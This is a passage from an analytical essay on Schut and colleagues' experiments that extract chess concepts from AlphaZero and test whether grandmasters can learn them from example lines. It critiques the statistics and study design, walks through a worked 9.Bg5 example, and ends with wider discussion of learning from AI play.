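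The principal variation leaves out what a prophylactic move prevents, but including a rejected line can recover it. Schut and colleagues also used rejected lines that branch off a few plies later, so v is less likely to reflect a chance feature of a single comparison. They preferred a v with few non-zero entries for a similar reason.

Most of the candidates failed one of two further checks. The first tested whether an early version of AlphaZero could learn the concept. Schut and colleagues picked a version that rarely chose the same best move as the final version in positions showing the concept, then trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This check removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second compared AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games and kept a concept only if v was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

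The surviving concepts are hard to name, as one example shows. White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king, and most players would continue the attack by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to c1 and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This slow plan gives Black time to respond, but no other plan keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and warn that any label oversimplifies it. A player who knew only that phrase would have little idea when to stop attacking and retreat the queen.

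### Four grandmasters and no explanations

The grandmasters therefore got no labels. Each worked on three or four concepts, and the concepts differed between grandmasters so that the experiment could cover 13 in all. For each concept, they first tried to solve four positions, then saw the same positions with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried four new positions.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
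|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The earlier version gives the last score as 44%, which would be seven out of 16. Together, the grandmasters, who are among the best players in the world, solved 13 of 52 positions before seeing the lines and 24 of 51 afterwards.

The evidence for improvement is weaker than the reported standard error suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, so the standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32. The average gain is still more than twice that minimum, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

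But the grandmasters may have improved for reasons other than learning the concepts. After studying a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions, a grandmaster knows that the answer is often a strange-looking move and may start looking for such moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that top players search for unusual ideas anyway. A control group could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's lines from unrelated positions before taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues ran this comparison with their machine student, which learned much less from random positions than from positions that shared a concept. They had no human control group, and world champions are hard to recruit.

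An answer also counted as correct only if it agreed with AlphaZero. This standard is reasonable because AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, but a grandmaster who found a different move of nearly equal value would have scored nothing, and one who learned to imitate AlphaZero's habits would have gained points whether or not those habits mattered in the position. In the first experiment, the students' scores came from Stockfish's evaluation of the final position, so a good alternative could still earn most of the credit.

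### The bishop that goes to g5 and comes back

In one of the positions, the grandmaster played 9.Be3, developing the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, which provokes Black into attacking the bishop with a pawn. In AlphaZero's line, Black pushes the pawn to h6 and the bishop retreats to e3. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7. A reader who sees only the first three plies of this line would think White had wasted a move.

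The difference starts to matter at move 13. By then Black has castled, and White's queen has captured a pawn on d4. Black has just moved a knight to g4, and White captures it with a pawn, although this lets Black take the white queen. White recaptures and has a knight and a bishop for the queen, which is six points for nine by the usual count. With the pawn on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White stands better, but according to Schut and colleagues, White would be lost if the pawn were on h7.

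This contrastive explanation is unusually good because it compares two moves that lead to nearly identical positions, identifies the one feature that differs, and gives the result with and without it. BinProp's nearby negatives could only approximate such a test. The quiet move also has an intermediate goal that anyone can recognise, a black pawn on h6, which appears one ply later.

Even so, the explanation is incomplete. The published line covers only one reply to the bishop move, so it doesn't show what White gains if Black leaves the pawn alone. It also ends without White regaining any material. White gives up the queen for long-term advantages and keeps bringing out pieces, so the reader still has to trust AlphaZero's evaluation that a vulnerable king is worth more than three points of material.

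The grandmaster who missed this move also failed to solve the other three positions for the same concept at first, but solved two of the four new ones after studying AlphaZero's lines. In one of the other three positions, a quiet queen move to d2 prepares a pawn sacrifice on b4 five moves later. After seeing the line, the grandmaster explained that the queen move stops a black knight from reaching e4, protects a pawn on f4, and puts the queen on a better square for the sacrifice. The first two reasons are prophylactic or defensive, and a player could use all three.

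It is less clear what the bishop move and the queen move have in common, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. They describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach strategic and prophylactic goals, which would fit many good moves. The grandmaster could explain each move separately but may have had no better description of the idea behind both.

Schut and colleagues discuss one concept that a grandmaster failed to learn, with examples in which White plays 33.g4 and 18.a4. Both are pawn moves that neither capture nor give check, but they come at different stages of the game and on opposite sides of the board. Unless someone explains what such moves share, a player has to guess it from the lines and may guess wrong. The new positions may also have been harder. With four positions per concept, one or two difficult ones could hide whatever the grandmaster had learned.

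### Whether examples can teach what words do not

The grandmasters' gains suggest that people can pick up an idea from examples before anyone has described it. Evidence from outside chess also suggests this. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people who learned from machine players chose machine-like moves more often than people in all-human groups. The difference persisted in the fourth generation of learners, who had no direct contact with the machines. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs arrived, as they broke away from traditional strategies. However, those players had plenty of other help, including analysis and discussion of the new moves, so their progress can't be credited to examples alone.

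No experiment has directly compared the two ways of teaching. The grandmasters got lines without words, while the students' texts combined words and moves. Das and Chernova's beginners did not improve significantly when shown only the best move, although they saw one move at a time rather than a whole line. A grandmaster can work out what each move in a line is for, as the comment on the queen move shows, but a beginner usually can't and may need someone to explain the moves. So the grandmasters in the second experiment may also have learned partly through words, by explaining the moves to themselves.

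Examples also need to have something in common. Schut and colleagues used a program to group positions by the plan behind the moves, much as trainers group puzzles by theme. Roycroft had every correct move for his endgame but no such grouping, and he only partly mastered it. The comparison is loose because his task was much longer and he was not a master, but it suggests that sorting the examples is part of the explanation, even if the person sorting them has no name for the groups.

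A player can find a move without understanding it. They could choose the bishop move to g5 because AlphaZero tends to provoke pawn moves, but miss the queen sacrifice that justifies it. In the grandmasters' test, Schut and colleagues partly guarded against this by counting a right move with wrong reasoning as wrong. This is stricter than the marking of most chess puzzles, but it relies on what the grandmasters wrote about their thinking. A strong player may find a move for good reasons and describe them badly, as Anand remembers doing in the early 1990s.

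The students' test offers another check, since a player who understands a plan should be able to continue it when the opponent plays something else. The two designs would work well together. Players could study a set of AlphaZero's lines and then, without them, play new positions against several replies. The new positions should include some in which the idea fails. For the queen sacrifice, one could have Black's pawn on h7 instead of h6, so that the same moves lose. Someone who has only learned to copy AlphaZero might give up the queen in both positions, but a player who knows why the sacrifice depends on the pawn being on h6 would keep the queen when the pawn is on h7.
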